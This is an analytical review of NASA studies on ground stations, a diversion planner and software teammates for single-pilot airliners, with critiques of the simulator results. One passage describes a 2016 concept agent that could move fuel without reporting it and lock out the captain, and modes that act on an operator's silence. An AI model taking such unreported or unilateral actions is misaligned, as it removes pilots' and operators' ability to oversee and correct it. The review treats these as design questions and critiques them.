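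In 2010 five crews of airline pilots tried the planner in a full-motion simulator, flying simulated aircraft with damage to a wing or the tail. In mild weather it gave no measurable advantage, because a large airport nearby was usually the best choice and the pilots found it without help. In bad weather it generally led to quicker decisions. In a few hard scenarios, crews with the planner chose an airport in four or five minutes, while crews with a simple list of nearby airports took more than 20. Meuleau and colleagues warn that the samples were small and that the pilots grew familiar with the scenarios.

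Several crews rejected the planner's advice and chose Colorado Springs for its 13,000-foot runway. The planner had ranked it low because of blowing snow and a strong crosswind, and nearly all of those crews lost control. The top-ranked runway was only 7,000 feet long but had good visibility and a strong headwind, and the crews that chose it generally landed safely.

The planner was sometimes wrong too. Pilots considered rough ground near the approach, which the planner ignored. Its designers also concluded that it gave too little weight to crosswinds when the rudder was damaged, and to high touchdown speed, which can burst tyres. Overriding the planner can therefore be a fatal mistake or a necessary correction, and a pilot is more likely to know which if the display shows the factors behind the ranking.

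Between 2013 and 2017, NASA converted the planner into a ground tool that covered many aircraft over a much wider area. The tool used airport weather reports and recorded airport broadcasts, satellite position data, terrain, the condition of the aircraft, and data on airports and runways. It scored the risks en route, on approach and at landing, along with fuel, distance and the facilities at each airport, and combined the scores into a total. Operators could restrict a request, for instance by runway length.

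The move to the ground changed the planning problem. For a damaged aircraft, safety and time matter most. A dispatcher also has to deal with heart attacks, cuts, failed anti-skid brakes and closed airports, and Lachter and colleagues list medical care, maintenance and convenience as further criteria. A flight with failed anti-skid brakes needs a long runway and probably a mechanic, but being near a hospital hardly matters. No single ranking of airports suits all these events, so the planner needed weights that vary with the event.

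### One medical emergency, from alert to new route

The operator's main display is a list of up to 30 aircraft, with their routes, arrival times, pilots and number of people on board. A map above the list shows where they are. A copy of the selected aircraft's instruments and controls is to one side, which the operator can look at but not use. The operator does a dispatcher's job and, unlike the ground pilot in NASA's wider concept, cannot fly the aircraft remotely.

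Software checks every flight and raises an alert if an aircraft deviates from its path or clearance, if weather threatens the route or destination, if a system fails, or if the pilot does not acknowledge a cockpit alert. Red alerts need immediate attention, amber alerts can wait, and green alerts are advisory. These priorities correspond to cockpit warnings, cautions and advisories. A second label shows whether the operator is expected to act or whether the pilot or another agent is responsible.

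The second label shows who is supposed to act, which matters when one person follows 30 flights. Without it, an operator might leave a problem that nobody else is handling to look at a more urgent one that a pilot already has under control. But the person who is supposed to act may not be doing so. The alert for an unacknowledged cockpit warning detects one form of this failure.

If a passenger falls critically ill, none of the automatic checks will detect it, so the operator will most likely hear of it from the captain by radio. The aircraft list then highlights the flight in amber or red while the operator works on it.

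The operator selects the Medical Emergency play. A play is a prepared plan that divides the tasks for one kind of event between the operator and the automation. The station had 13 of them. Selecting one starts the diversion planner with weights preset for that event and opens a checklist with the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue.

In Brandt and colleagues' example, the play gives the most weight to the distance to medical facilities and the time of arrival. The planner ranks Cheyenne first, with a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver is closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre is farther from the airport. The operator sees these reasons in a table, with sliders above it showing the weights.

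The table gives distances in nautical miles and describes other factors in plain words because pilots had found the planner's numerical scores misleading. An operator can check a distance of three nautical miles against a map or local knowledge, which isn't possible with a medical score of 0.8.

The map shows the suggested route in grey, and a window gives the weather broadcast at Cheyenne, the runway, a rating of the path and a few reasons for the suggestion. The operator can ask for the same ratings for an airport that the planner did not recommend. If the patient's condition makes arrival time matter more than the hospital, the operator can move the sliders and run the planner again.

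Once the operator and the captain agree on an airport, the operator sends the route to the aircraft by data link, and the captain asks air traffic control to approve it. The operator then decides how closely to keep following the flight and either leaves its priority raised or returns it to green.

Three people therefore handle the plan before the aircraft turns, but their checks are not fully independent. The controller checks the route against other traffic and has no reason to check the hospital. The captain may rely only on the operator for information about the trauma centre, and the operator may rely only on the planner. If the database is wrong about Cheyenne, all three can do their jobs properly and still send the patient to the wrong place.

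Plays also save time in an emergency. Lachter and colleagues argue that plays move much of the negotiation to quieter periods, when an airline can discuss how heavily to weigh a hospital against an early arrival. During the emergency, the operator only has to pick the play and adjust it if the case is unusual.

The choice of play therefore matters, because the wrong play starts the planner with the wrong weights. Lachter and colleagues reported that operators did not always understand what a play was meant to achieve. The plays were also checklists without branches, so they had no prepared alternative for a patient who suddenly got worse on the way to Cheyenne.

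### What an operator learns by moving the weights

A simplified and invented example shows what the sliders can do. Brandt and colleagues do not give the planner's formula, so the example uses the simplest one, a weighted sum:

total = (medical weight × medical score) + (time weight × time score) + (fuel weight × fuel score)

Higher scores are better. The first set of weights is 0.5 for medical care, 0.3 for time and 0.2 for fuel. The second is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

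| Airport | Medical care | Time | Fuel | Total, first weights | Total, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

A wins by a wide margin with the first weights, but B wins narrowly with the second. The airports are the same in both cases, so the operator learns that the recommendation depends on a judgment about the patient, which a doctor or the captain may be better placed to make than the planner.

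The operator can also find out how firm the recommendation is. Subtracting one total from the other gives

A − B = 0.4 × medical weight − 0.2 × time weight

Fuel doesn't affect the ranking because the airports score the same on it. B ranks above A when time has more than twice the weight of medical care. With the fuel weight fixed at 0.2, that happens when the weight on time passes about 0.53. If an operator's own weighting is close to that point, the airports are nearly tied, and the operator can reasonably let the captain's familiarity with one of them decide. If B wins only under a weighting that nobody would defend, the operator can accept A quickly.

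Moving the sliders does not expose a wrong input. Suppose the hospital near A has closed its emergency department, so A's true medical score is 0.2. With the first weights, A's true total is 0.42, below B's 0.63, but the screen still shows 0.77 for A. A worried operator might raise the weight on medical care, which would increase A's false lead.

A missing factor is even harder to notice. If a flood has closed the road from A to the hospital and the planner has no data on roads, no slider setting will reveal the problem. This happened with the Emergency Landing Planner, which ignored rough ground. Pilots noticed the omission because they knew to look for it.

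The weighted sum can also favor an airport that the aircraft cannot reach. If airport C were out of range, it would score 0 for fuel, but with scores of 1.0 for medical care and time, its total under the first weights would still be 0.8, higher than A's. The older planner would have eliminated C because it multiplied probabilities. A planner that adds scores needs firm limits as well as weights, and the operator needs to know which limits are in force.

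These cases show the limits of two-way communication in the prototype. The operator could tell the planner what mattered and have it rate a different airport, but Brandt and colleagues describe no way to give it a new fact, such as the closure of the emergency department. Lachter and colleagues listed the limited ability to suggest alternatives among the issues they had not addressed. An operator who knows about the closure can still choose B, but the display will keep recommending A.

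### A general agent, and crew training for software

The researchers proposed a "HAT (human-autonomy teaming) agent" so that these functions would not have to be rebuilt for every new tool. The agent is a layer of software between the operator's display and whatever automation does the work. An operator could ask the agent why the automation recommends A, how A compares with B, or what would happen if the weather got worse. The agent would get the answers from the automation and return them with alternatives, predicted outcomes, reasons and a level of confidence.

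The agent would also store the plays. Each would include a goal, the risks to that goal and ways to reduce them, and the agent would keep checking for those risks. On the flight to Cheyenne, it might watch for fog or a closed runway and have another airport ready. It would also store who has authority, how much time is available and when it may interrupt. It would need rules on interrupting because the tested station's voice announcements played over the operator's and pilot's speech.

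Such an agent is limited by the automation beneath it. According to Shively's *Tech Activity Update* (2017), the automation must supply explanations, an estimate of its own confidence, and a way to communicate. If the diversion planner doesn't calculate a confidence level, the agent can't report one. Lachter and colleagues also doubted that two-way communication would suit urgent situations, or automation without explicit structure, such as a neural network. The diversion planner's structure made it an easy case, because it already had named factors and weights that a designer could display.

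Battiste and colleagues (2018) wrote that nobody yet knew how far one agent could serve many kinds of automation. NASA researchers Pradhan, Keeler and colleagues (2024) later tried the idea in a simulation where a teaming assistant supported one person operating several small drones over a wildfire.

In their paper on crew resource management for automated teammates, Shively and colleagues asked what each skill that airlines teach their crews would require of software. Good crews compare several options before deciding. Software with the same skill would have to evaluate an option that the operator proposes, explain its own, and compare the two. They suggest a "scratch pad" on which the operator sketches a course of action and gets back the likely risk, fuel use and arrival time. The prototype's ratings for airports it had not recommended were a small step toward this.

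Crews also brief each other before a flight. Software can easily receive the flight plan, but the plan does not include concerns such as the captain's unease about the weather at the alternate airport. Shively and colleagues propose a briefing interface where the crew could enter such concerns and set working agreements with the software. An agreement might let the software propose a new route only when the reduction in cost or risk passes a threshold, so that it does not interrupt every time the wind shifts.

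Other skills are harder to transfer. Software might detect that the operator is overloaded and take over a task, but the operator then has to notice that the task has moved when they have the least attention to spare. Shively and colleagues suggest a button or dial that lets the operator choose when to hand over work. That protects the operator's awareness, but it gives an overloaded person one more thing to remember.

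Challenging the captain is also different for software than for a human colleague. Shively and colleagues point out that fear won't hold software back, as it might a junior officer, and that the difficulty is getting the human to listen. A colleague can touch the captain on the shoulder or change tone, and software needs some equivalent that busy people won't learn to ignore.

### How much of a teammate it was

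Battiste and colleagues wrote that their prototype agent "only mimics intelligence", because programmers had supplied the knowledge it presented and it had learned nothing from the world. But whether software learns has little to do with whether it works as a teammate. A planner could learn from thousands of diversions and still give the operator a bare list of airports. A better test is whether the planner and the operator depend on each other, because interdependence separates a team from a division of labour.

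By that test the prototype was partly a teammate, though closer to a good adviser with some clerical duties than to a second pilot. An operator with 30 flights depended on the alerts to know where to look. The planner depended on the operator for the play and the weights, and its answer changed when the operator changed them. But Brandt and colleagues describe no check by the software on the operator's choice of play. Without one, an operator who chose the wrong play could get a well-explained recommendation that didn't address the actual problem. Lachter and colleagues acknowledged that the roles in a play needed to be more flexible.

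The prototype's authority was also fixed. The automation could carry out the blue tasks in a checklist, but the operator always executed the recommendation, and the captain dealt with air traffic control. In the 2016 patterns, Shively and colleagues described an agent that could move fuel without necessarily reporting it, clear a diversion with the controllers and, in the extreme case, lock out the captain. The prototype had much less authority than that, so its tests could not show how people would cope with an agent that had such powers.

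With fixed authority, the operator always knows whose decision it is, and no aircraft gets a new route from the ground unless a person sends it. But every flight has to wait for that person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a storm closes an airport with ten flights on the way and each diversion takes the operator three minutes. The tenth flight waits 27 minutes before anyone starts on it. The operator will be tempted to save time by accepting the planner's top-ranked airport for every flight.

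The project was already moving beyond this arrangement in 2017. *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station* (Ho, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) described an agent for the same kind of station that could complete some tasks in a play by itself. It could work out diversions and send new routes to aircraft "when it is safe and appropriate". Whoever writes the rule for what is safe and appropriate makes part of the operator's decision in advance.

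By 2021, Shively was presenting an agent with three modes. In "select", it offers several options and the operator picks one. In "veto", it presents a solution and carries that out unless the operator intervenes. In "auto", it acts and informs the operator. Working agreements determine which mode applies. Shively called them "a path to full autonomy" because the tasks can stay the same while people do less of the work as the automation improves and they trust it more.

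For the ten flights, "select" requires the operator to make ten decisions, while "veto" requires the operator to raise any objection before each of ten deadlines. "Auto" removes the queue, but the operator learns of each route only after the agent has acted. "Veto" has the same flaw as the countdown in the naval pattern, since it treats a busy operator's silence as consent. If the captain still has to accept the route, a human checks it, but that human is a lone pilot who knows less than the dispatcher about the other airports.

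Battiste and colleagues required that the level of automation change at the operator's direction or under a prior agreement. They were wary of adaptive systems, which change the level on their own and so take away the human's right to delegate. The three modes can meet this requirement if the operator can move a flight from "auto" back to "select" while there is still time to choose another airport.

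## Simulator experiments that separated or removed the second pilot

The diversion planner takes over one part of a second pilot's work. It grew out of simulator experiments that NASA began after 2012 to study what a crew loses when the second pilot works elsewhere or is absent. Researchers at the Ames centre in California moved the second pilot to another room and then to a ground station. A team from the Langley centre in Virginia and the FAA removed the second pilot and made parts of the simulated aircraft fail.

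Lone pilots can manage an easy flight. In a small NASA study, pilots flew alone from gate to gate in a present-day cockpit. Johnson reported in *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft* (2015) that their only errors were missed call signs. But the pilots felt they could not have handled bad weather, an unfamiliar airport or any kind of failure alone. The other experiments therefore used difficult flights, where a second pilot should matter most.

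### Ten crews, together and apart

Ten two-pilot crews flew a simple simulator both side by side and in separate rooms. When separated, each pilot had a set of controls, and the two could talk over an open voice line. Every flight had a problem that forced the crew to consider diverting. The cockpit automation was the same in both arrangements and no better than that of current airliners.

The researchers found no difference in how well the crews flew. But Ligda, Fischer and colleagues report in *Effectiveness of Advanced Collaboration Tools on Crew Communication in Reduced Crew Operations* that video recordings showed separated pilots were more often confused about what the other was doing or had done, and about where to find things on the charts. Battiste and colleagues give examples of pilots' questions about who had control ("Do I have the aircraft or do you?"), an action in progress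 ("Are you entering the altitude?") and a finished action ("Did you put that in the CDU?", meaning the keypad of the flight management computer).

Pilots who sit together settle all of this by looking. A hand on the altitude knob shows who is changing the altitude, and a nod acknowledges the change. Pilots in separate rooms have to say each of these things aloud, and they may forget to or find the radio busy. Airline procedure already requires pilots to hand over control aloud, so it is a little surprising that the separated pilots also lost track of who had control. Presumably the spoken procedures depend on sight more than the manuals indicate.

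Johnson reports that most of the pilots preferred flying together, and that they rated the separated flights worse for safety, communication and coordination. Habit may explain part of that. Still, the lack of a performance difference is weak evidence that separating the pilots is safe. A crew can clear up this sort of confusion in a few seconds, so it does harm only when the crew doesn't have those seconds, and a study of ten crews is unlikely to include many such flights.

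### Displays in place of glances

The Ames team then built displays to supply the missing cues and tested them with 18 crews of airline pilots, who flew 108 flights in a high-fidelity Boeing 737 simulator. On a third of the flights, both pilots sat in the cockpit. On the rest, the captain started alone and called the first officer for help within two minutes of the first sign of trouble. The first officer sat at a ground station with a second set of controls. Half of the flights with separated crews had only a voice link, and the other half also had the new displays.

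Six small indicators each represented one duty, such as setting the speed or talking to air traffic control. An indicator was green for the pilot who held the duty and white for the other. Only the pilot taking over the flying could swap the colours, so neither pilot could hand over the aircraft before the other had accepted it. When either pilot turned the speed knob, an arrow appeared at both stations and a voice announced "speed". Once the new value had settled, it stayed on the indicator. The pilots could also share a chart page and watch each other on video.

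Again, the arrangement made no measurable difference to the flying. Expert pilots agreed with the crew's final choice of airport on 78% of flights with both pilots in the cockpit, 81% with only a voice link, and 78% with the displays.

The displays changed how separated crews talked. Crews talked to each other for 7 minutes 56 seconds per flight with the displays and 6 minutes 40 seconds without them. With the displays, they acknowledged each other more, spent more of their talk on options and plans, and talked less about the state of the flight and who was doing what. Ligda and colleagues infer that the displays gave the pilots routine information they would otherwise have had to ask for, which left them free to discuss the decision. This fits earlier research, in which crews who handled emergencies well talked more about plans.

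The shift in content was slight, though. The researchers sorted 13,324 remarks into five kinds and compared the two separated conditions with a chi-squared test, which gave 18.65. With so many remarks that is highly significant, but significance is not size. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, comes to

V = √(18.65 / 13,324) ≈ 0.04

The test also assumes the remarks were independent, but they came from only 18 crews, each with its own habits of speech. The displays improved on a voice link, but the researchers analysed talk only on the separated flights, so these data don't show how much the displays restored of what two pilots have when they sit side by side.

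Lachter, Brandt and colleagues (2014) report in *Toward single pilot operations* that crews rated the separated arrangement largely favourably but preferred the ordinary cockpit. Many captains found the video distracting. A few pilots wanted the camera to show the instrument panel too, so that they could see changes as their colleague made them, and they seem to have missed seeing their colleague's hands more than their colleague's face.

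Ligda and colleagues warn of "a false sense of sharedness". Two people looking at the same weather map may each assume that the other has drawn the same conclusion, but earlier studies found that even pilots with similar experience often drew different ones. The risk is probably greater between a pilot and a dispatcher. An indicator can show the ground operator that the captain has selected 250 knots, but the captain still has to explain why.

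### Why helping one flight meant leaving the others

The ground operators in this experiment also had a dispatcher's task, routing other aircraft around storms. When a captain asked for help, the operator turned to that flight and stopped rerouting the others. The operators were pilots, so lack of practice at dispatching may have contributed. But a first officer's work is also hard to do in short intervals, because the operator has to follow the aircraft's path, listen to the captain and keep their place in a checklist, and loses track when they look away to another flight.

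Battiste and colleagues concluded that an operator who helps a flight in trouble should have no other flights to look after, an arrangement they called dedicated assistance. Dispatchers already do something similar when a flight has to divert, by passing their normal flights to colleagues.

When one operator is dedicated to a single flight, the others have more to do. If ten operators follow 20 flights each and one flight needs dedicated assistance, the other nine operators share 199 flights, about 22 each, which seems manageable. If a line of storms means that four flights need dedicated assistance at once, six operators share 196, or nearly 33 each, and the same storms make many of those flights harder to follow. An airline would have to staff for such peaks or keep specialists in reserve. In slides for NASA's 2012 workshop on single-pilot flying, Sheridan listed among the arguments against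 it that it "just moves people to the ground". Whether it does depends more on how many flights need help at the same time than on the average number that need help.

### Does the helper need to know the flight already?

A reserve specialist joins a flight without having followed it beforehand. The alternative is a "hybrid" operator, trained as both dispatcher and pilot, who follows many flights and, when one needs help, keeps that flight and hands off the rest. Hybrid operators cost more to train but should already be familiar with the flight's situation.

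In *Pilot situation awareness and its implications for single pilot operations*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues (2015) tested whether following a flight beforehand helps a ground operator assist it when trouble arises. Thirty-five commercial pilots each worked six flights at the ground station, two in each of three conditions. In the specialist condition, they received an aircraft in trouble without having seen it or the weather around it before. In the two hybrid conditions, they first followed ten aircraft and answered calls from three of them, then received a further call requesting dedicated assistance. The aircraft in trouble had already called about something minor in one hybrid condition but not in the other. The problems included a failed hydraulic pump and a critically ill passenger, and every flight had to divert to an airport in the Rocky Mountains.

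Every two to four minutes, a tone announced a touchscreen question about the situation or the operator's workload. During the assistance, the three conditions did not differ in the share of correct answers, the share of unanswered questions or rated workload. Answering took an average of 4.97 seconds for specialists, 5.37 for hybrids who had taken an earlier call from the flight and 6.68 for hybrids who had not. Only the difference between specialists and hybrids without an earlier call was significant. The pilots also rated the specialist role slightly safer, and some said that as hybrids they had confused the current problem with an earlier caller's.

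This is decent evidence that a specialist who joins a flight with no prior knowledge of it will not be badly lost. The set-up even favoured the hybrids in one respect, because all ten aircraft were in the same region and shared its weather, whereas a real dispatcher's flights may be spread across the country. Brandt and colleagues also offer a plausible explanation. After an engine failure, an operator needs the checklist and the weather at the nearest airports, both of which a good ground station displays, and no longer needs the arrival time at the original destination.

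Battiste and colleagues drew a bolder conclusion, that the choice between the two roles could be based on economic grounds. That would require the roles to be equivalent, and failing to find a difference does not establish equivalence. With few participants or a noisy measure, a significance test can miss a real difference because the observed difference is no larger than chance would readily produce.

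To show equivalence, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference they would tolerate, then check whether the confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, lies wholly inside that limit. For example, an airline might accept specialists who take up to 10 seconds longer than hybrids to give useful help. A measured delay of 3 seconds would not be statistically significant with an interval of either −8 to 14 or −1 to 7, but only the second interval would meet the airline's limit, because the first leaves open a delay of 14 seconds. Brandt and colleagues set no such limit. Their sample was also smaller than it looks, since the degrees of freedom in their tests imply that only 26 pilots were included in the comparison of answering times and only 22 in the comparison of workload during assistance.

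I think the timing of the questions is the more serious weakness. A specialist's lack of knowledge should do the most harm in the first minute, and questions asked every two to four minutes will usually miss that minute. The paper reports awareness and ratings, but not how soon the operator first did something useful or how good the diversion was.

Brandt and colleagues also acknowledge that they ran only en-route flights, and that the time their operators took to catch up might be too long after an aborted landing. They suggest scheduling a ground operator in advance for every departure and arrival, like a harbour pilot who boards each ship at the port. If a two-hour flight has a ground operator to itself for 20 minutes at each end, it uses one for a third of its duration. An airline with 200 such flights in the air would need about 67 people for this duty alone, compared with 200 first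 officers, or the ten dispatchers who follow those flights today.

### Ten people try out a station for many aircraft

In its fourth experiment, NASA removed flying from the ground operator's job and tested an early version of its station for following many flights, including the alerts and diversion planner. Five certified dispatchers and five airline pilots worked through hour-long scenarios, each with about six diversions.

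Both groups liked the station and said that the alerts made monitoring less work. One participant liked being able to check the planner's advice against the airport's weather broadcast, because "you don't just blindly trust, you can verify". The speech recognition was unreliable, and the operators made little use of it. Dispatchers were eager for the extra information and tools, while pilots were warier of interruptions from the ground. These attitudes could easily conflict, because an alert that a dispatcher welcomes may lead to a radio call that interrupts a captain in the middle of a checklist.

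A diversion every ten minutes is a demanding test of a prototype, but the experiment does not establish whether one person can look after a fleet. It had ten participants, did not compare the prototype with another station, and relied mostly on opinions. A more informative measure would be how long an alert from one flight goes unanswered while the operator arranges a diversion for another.

### Real failures with two pilots, one resting or one alone

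The Langley and FAA experiment had no ground pilot and no new automation, so it measured the shortfall that either would have to make up. Thirty-six current 737-800 pilots, in 18 crews from five airlines, spent two days flying an airline training simulator from Denver towards Albuquerque around a line of storms. The researchers staged six kinds of failure. In the three described below, six flights had both pilots on duty, six had a captain who was resting when the failure began, and six had only one pilot. The resting captain could neither see nor hear the cockpit and returned after a fixed two-minute delay.

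*Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) gives the overall results from a 2017 paper by Randall Bailey and colleagues at NASA. Across the failures, lone pilots had a significantly higher workload than either kind of crew. When the workload passed a certain point, they dropped tasks, and errors followed. Lone pilots made more errors than crews with a resting captain, although errors occurred in every arrangement and the team had not finished analysing them. The pilots rated the safety of flying alone as unacceptable even when nothing failed. When something failed, they generally rated the safety of the resting-captain flights as unacceptable too.

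Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, describe a large hydraulic leak a few minutes before the descent. Crews with both pilots on duty started the right checklist in just under a minute, while crews with a resting captain and pilots flying alone took about three times as long. For the crews with a resting captain, the two-minute wait for the captain explains the delay. The lone pilots were slow because the leak had disconnected the autopilot, so they had to fly by hand while they looked for the checklist.

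Two of the six lone pilots lost track of the aircraft. One meant to hold altitude but selected a different autopilot mode, and lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before noticing. The other worked through the checklist with the autopilot off. The aircraft was well trimmed and stayed on its path until the automatic throttle reduced thrust for the descent. The aircraft then lost 12,000 feet over almost ten minutes before the pilot reached a note that a second autopilot was available and switched it on. Air traffic control had cleared that descent, so it caused no harm. A second pilot checking the altimeter would probably have caught both errors.

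When one captain returned, the first officer had the checklist open but did not say how much of it was complete. The captain assumed the first part was done and continued from there, and the crew never turned off the overheating pumps or switched on the standby rudder system.

For the hydraulic failure, lone pilots rated their workload at 53 out of 100 on average, against 29 and 35 for the two kinds of crew. With so few flights this difference was not significant, but it was significant across all the failures together, so it would have been wrong to take the hydraulic result as proof of equal workload. The comparison of hybrids and specialists can be misread in the same way.

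A broken generator drive shaft gave the pilots more to diagnose because it set off warnings all over the overhead panel. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues explain in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure* that only one of three plausible checklists included disconnecting the drive to prevent further damage or a fire. Four of the six crews with both pilots on duty ran that checklist, compared with two of the six crews with a resting captain and two of the six lone pilots. This is weak evidence on its own, because if crew size made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in favour of the full crews about one time in five.

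The power shortage also kept tripping the air-conditioning units, which somebody had to keep resetting. Seven of the 18 flights lost cabin pressure as a result. Three of those seven had a lone pilot, and none of these pilots put on an oxygen mask.

The hardest case was the loss of both generators with the auxiliary power unit already out of service. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues report in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure* that this left the pilot with no autopilot, no weather radar, one fewer radio and a battery that would last at least 30 minutes. The pilot had to fly by hand at night until landing.

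All six lone pilots quickly chose Denver without checking the weather anywhere else. The cloud base was 500 feet at Denver but 10,000 feet at Grand Junction, and three of the six crews with both pilots on duty found this out and went to Grand Junction. Judged on speed alone, the lone pilots' decisions would have ranked best. On two early flights the controllers did not mention Grand Junction as planned, which may have made the difference between the groups larger or smaller.

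No crew flew a good approach. One lone pilot never extended the flaps, touched down at 200 knots, above the design speed of the tyres, and ran off the side of the runway. A crew whose captain had returned to the cockpit landed harder than the aircraft's design limit and also ran off the side. Both steered back onto the runway before stopping. Werfelman quotes a statement in Bailey's paper that every pilot completed "a safe landing", which must mean only that nobody crashed.

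Crews with a returned captain landed less well than other crews, even though both pilots had by then been working together for more than 20 minutes. After the other failures, these crews did as well as the others once the captain had caught up. Etherington and colleagues could not explain why the handicap lasted this time, and with six crews, the difference may be due to which pilots were in them.

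### The job these flights leave for an autonomous teammate

A software teammate for these pilots would have to do much more than recommend airports. While the pilot reads a checklist, it would have to monitor the aircraft's path and alert the pilot to an unintended descent. It would have to trace many warning lights to one broken shaft and keep checking for consequences that the checklist omits. Before a lone pilot settled on the nearest airport, it would ask air traffic control about the weather at the others. When a second person joined, from the bunk or from the ground, it would show which steps were complete. The software would add another party whose actions nobody can see, so it would need its own equivalent of the green and white indicators.

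Bailey's team ranked reliable detection of a pilot who is becoming impaired as the most important requirement. None of these crew experiments included a pilot who gradually became impaired while flying. NASA had begun studying the problem elsewhere. Johnson mentions a study of 60 people that tried to tell from brain signals whether a pilot was taking in information or merely looking at it. The results were promising but hard to interpret.

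None of these experiments compared two pilots in the cockpit with one pilot on board and a ground pilot with good software after both generators had failed. At Ames, separated pilots had help from the ground, but the researchers did not compare them with a lone pilot facing the same trouble. At Langley, lone pilots faced severe failures without a ground pilot. The ground pilot in Brandt's experiment had a fast data link and could do everything a first officer does except fly by hand, which was most of the work after the generators failed. Such a ground pilot could still run the checklist and find Grand Junction, provided that the aircraft had enough power left to run the data link.

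## Experiments with teaming features switched on and off

The ten people who tried NASA's early ground station had nothing to compare it with. For the next version, the researchers had each participant work one session with the teaming features and one without. Brandt and colleagues published the participants' ratings in 2017, and *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, by Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, reported how long the same people took and where they looked. The operators strongly preferred the features but took longer to reroute a flight with them. A follow-up experiment put the same tools in the cockpit, where pilots also preferred them and worked no faster.

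### One station in two versions

The participants were four dispatchers with a median of 11 years' experience and two airline pilots who had each flown more than 10,000 hours. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant worked two 50-minute scenarios, following up to 30 flights over the western United States. Some began with the features on and others with them off. Each scenario called for about six diversions, for reasons such as a lavatory fire, an open cargo door, a critically ill passenger or bad weather at the destination.

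In both versions, the operator called a play and the diversion planner returned a ranked list of airports, but what came with the list differed.

| Part of the station | Features on | Features off |
|---|---|---|
| Plays that start the planner | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked list of airports | Yes | Yes |
| Table of the factors behind the ranking | Yes | No |
| Adjustable weights | Yes | No |
| Checklist | On screen, with the automation's tasks marked | On paper |
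| Reasons in a window on the map | Yes | Accounts differ |

The two accounts in the last row conflict. Brandt and colleagues write that a window with the airport's weather broadcast, runway, path rating and reasoning statements appeared "regardless of condition". Strybel and colleagues show only the weather broadcast on the map when the features were off, and label that version of the planner "No reasoning". If Brandt's account is right, operators could always read some reasons for a recommendation, and the experiment tested what a table and sliders added. If Strybel's is right, the experiment compared recommendations with and without explanations. It is unclear from the published descriptions which experiment NASA ran.

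The conference slides by Brandt and colleagues differ from their paper in two less important ways. The slides list about 40 aircraft per scenario, where the paper has up to 30, and an average usefulness rating for the planner of 5.83 out of 9, where the paper has 7.33. The paper reports 5.83 as the average for a different question, whether the recommendations matched what the participant would have chosen, so the slide probably contains a copying error.

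### Surer, and slower

The table below shows the main ratings and behavioural measures. Ratings run from 1 to 9, and times are in seconds per route change. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the features had no effect.

| Measure | Features on | Features off | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own choice of airport | 7.83 | 6.33 | .01 |
| Confidence in the planner's recommendations | 6.67 | 5.33 | .17 |
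| Recommendations were acceptable | 6.67 | 5.33 | .12 |
| Would rely on the planner without hesitation | 5.67 | 5.17 | .41 |
| Time to change a route | 101.2 | 63.7 | .026 |
| Looking at the planner | 53.6 | 27.5 | .009 |
| Looking at the traffic map | 38.0 | 20.7 | .10 |
| Looking at other displays | 9.6 | 15.5 | .06 |

The rise in the operators' confidence in their own choices is fairly solid for so small a study. The test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 2.4 points, and the result would remain significant after correction for the five comparisons of this kind in the paper. Their willingness to rely on the planner without hesitation hardly changed. This is roughly what the designers wanted, because it suggests that operators used the extra information to support their own judgment. But confidence is useful only if it matches the quality of the decision, and the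 researchers did not grade the diversions.

At the end of the test day, the participants compared the two versions directly on a scale from 1 (features off) to 9 (features on). Their average ratings were between 8.33 and 8.67 on all five questions, which covered keeping up with important issues, situation awareness, integration of information, workload and efficiency. The ratings are so similar that they may mostly reflect a general preference for the new version. The rating for keeping up with important issues supports this interpretation, because much of the help with that task came from the station's alerts, which Brandt and colleagues describe as part of the basic station. The participants also knew which version was new.

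Their comments were more discriminating. One said that no dispatcher would be comfortable deciding "without knowing why", and another that the planner still "needs some TLC to be trusted". As a group, they were reluctant to let the planner make diversion decisions for them. The electronic checklist scored highest of any single feature, at 8.67, although one participant also wanted the paper version available.

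### What the extra time went on

Operators took about 37 seconds longer per route change with the features on. They spent 26 more seconds looking at the planner, 17 more on the map, and 6 fewer on the other displays. Using the sliders accounts for only part of the extra time. When operators did not use the sliders, they looked at the planner for 41.9 seconds, compared with 27.5 seconds with the features off, though that difference was not significant.

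More time could mean that operators scrutinised their options better. It is useful to know that the trauma centre is three miles from one airport and ten from another, and the lone pilots who quickly chose Denver after losing both generators showed that a fast decision is not necessarily a good one. The additional time could also mean extra work, since a bigger table takes longer to read whether or not it changes the decision. Strybel and colleagues asked whether the additional time "result[ed] in better resolutions" but had no data to answer the question.

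The share of looking time that operators spent on the other displays, which held the flight instruments, airport charts and a national map, fell from 21% to 9% with the features on. The drop narrowly missed significance. Strybel and colleagues had suggested that time spent on these displays might indicate how far operators were verifying the planner's advice. On that reading, operators spent longer studying the table that explained the planner's recommendation and compared it less with other information. That would be a concern, because a longer look at the table would not expose a wrong entry in the planner's database. However, operators may have looked at the other displays less because the table contained what they would otherwise have looked up.

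In each version, the three looking times add up exactly to the time per route change (53.6 + 38.0 + 9.6 = 101.2, and 27.5 + 20.7 + 15.5 = 63.7). This leaves no time for reading the paper checklist that operators had when the features were off. Perhaps they rarely consulted it during the timed part of the task. But if the researchers calculated the total from the looking times, they left out any time spent reading the checklist, and the version without the features was slower than it appears.

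Taken at face value, the delay would matter most when several flights need help at the same time. The tenth flight in a queue would wait more than five minutes longer. An airline might accept the longer wait in exchange for better diversions, but it would need evidence that they were better.

### Who moved the weights

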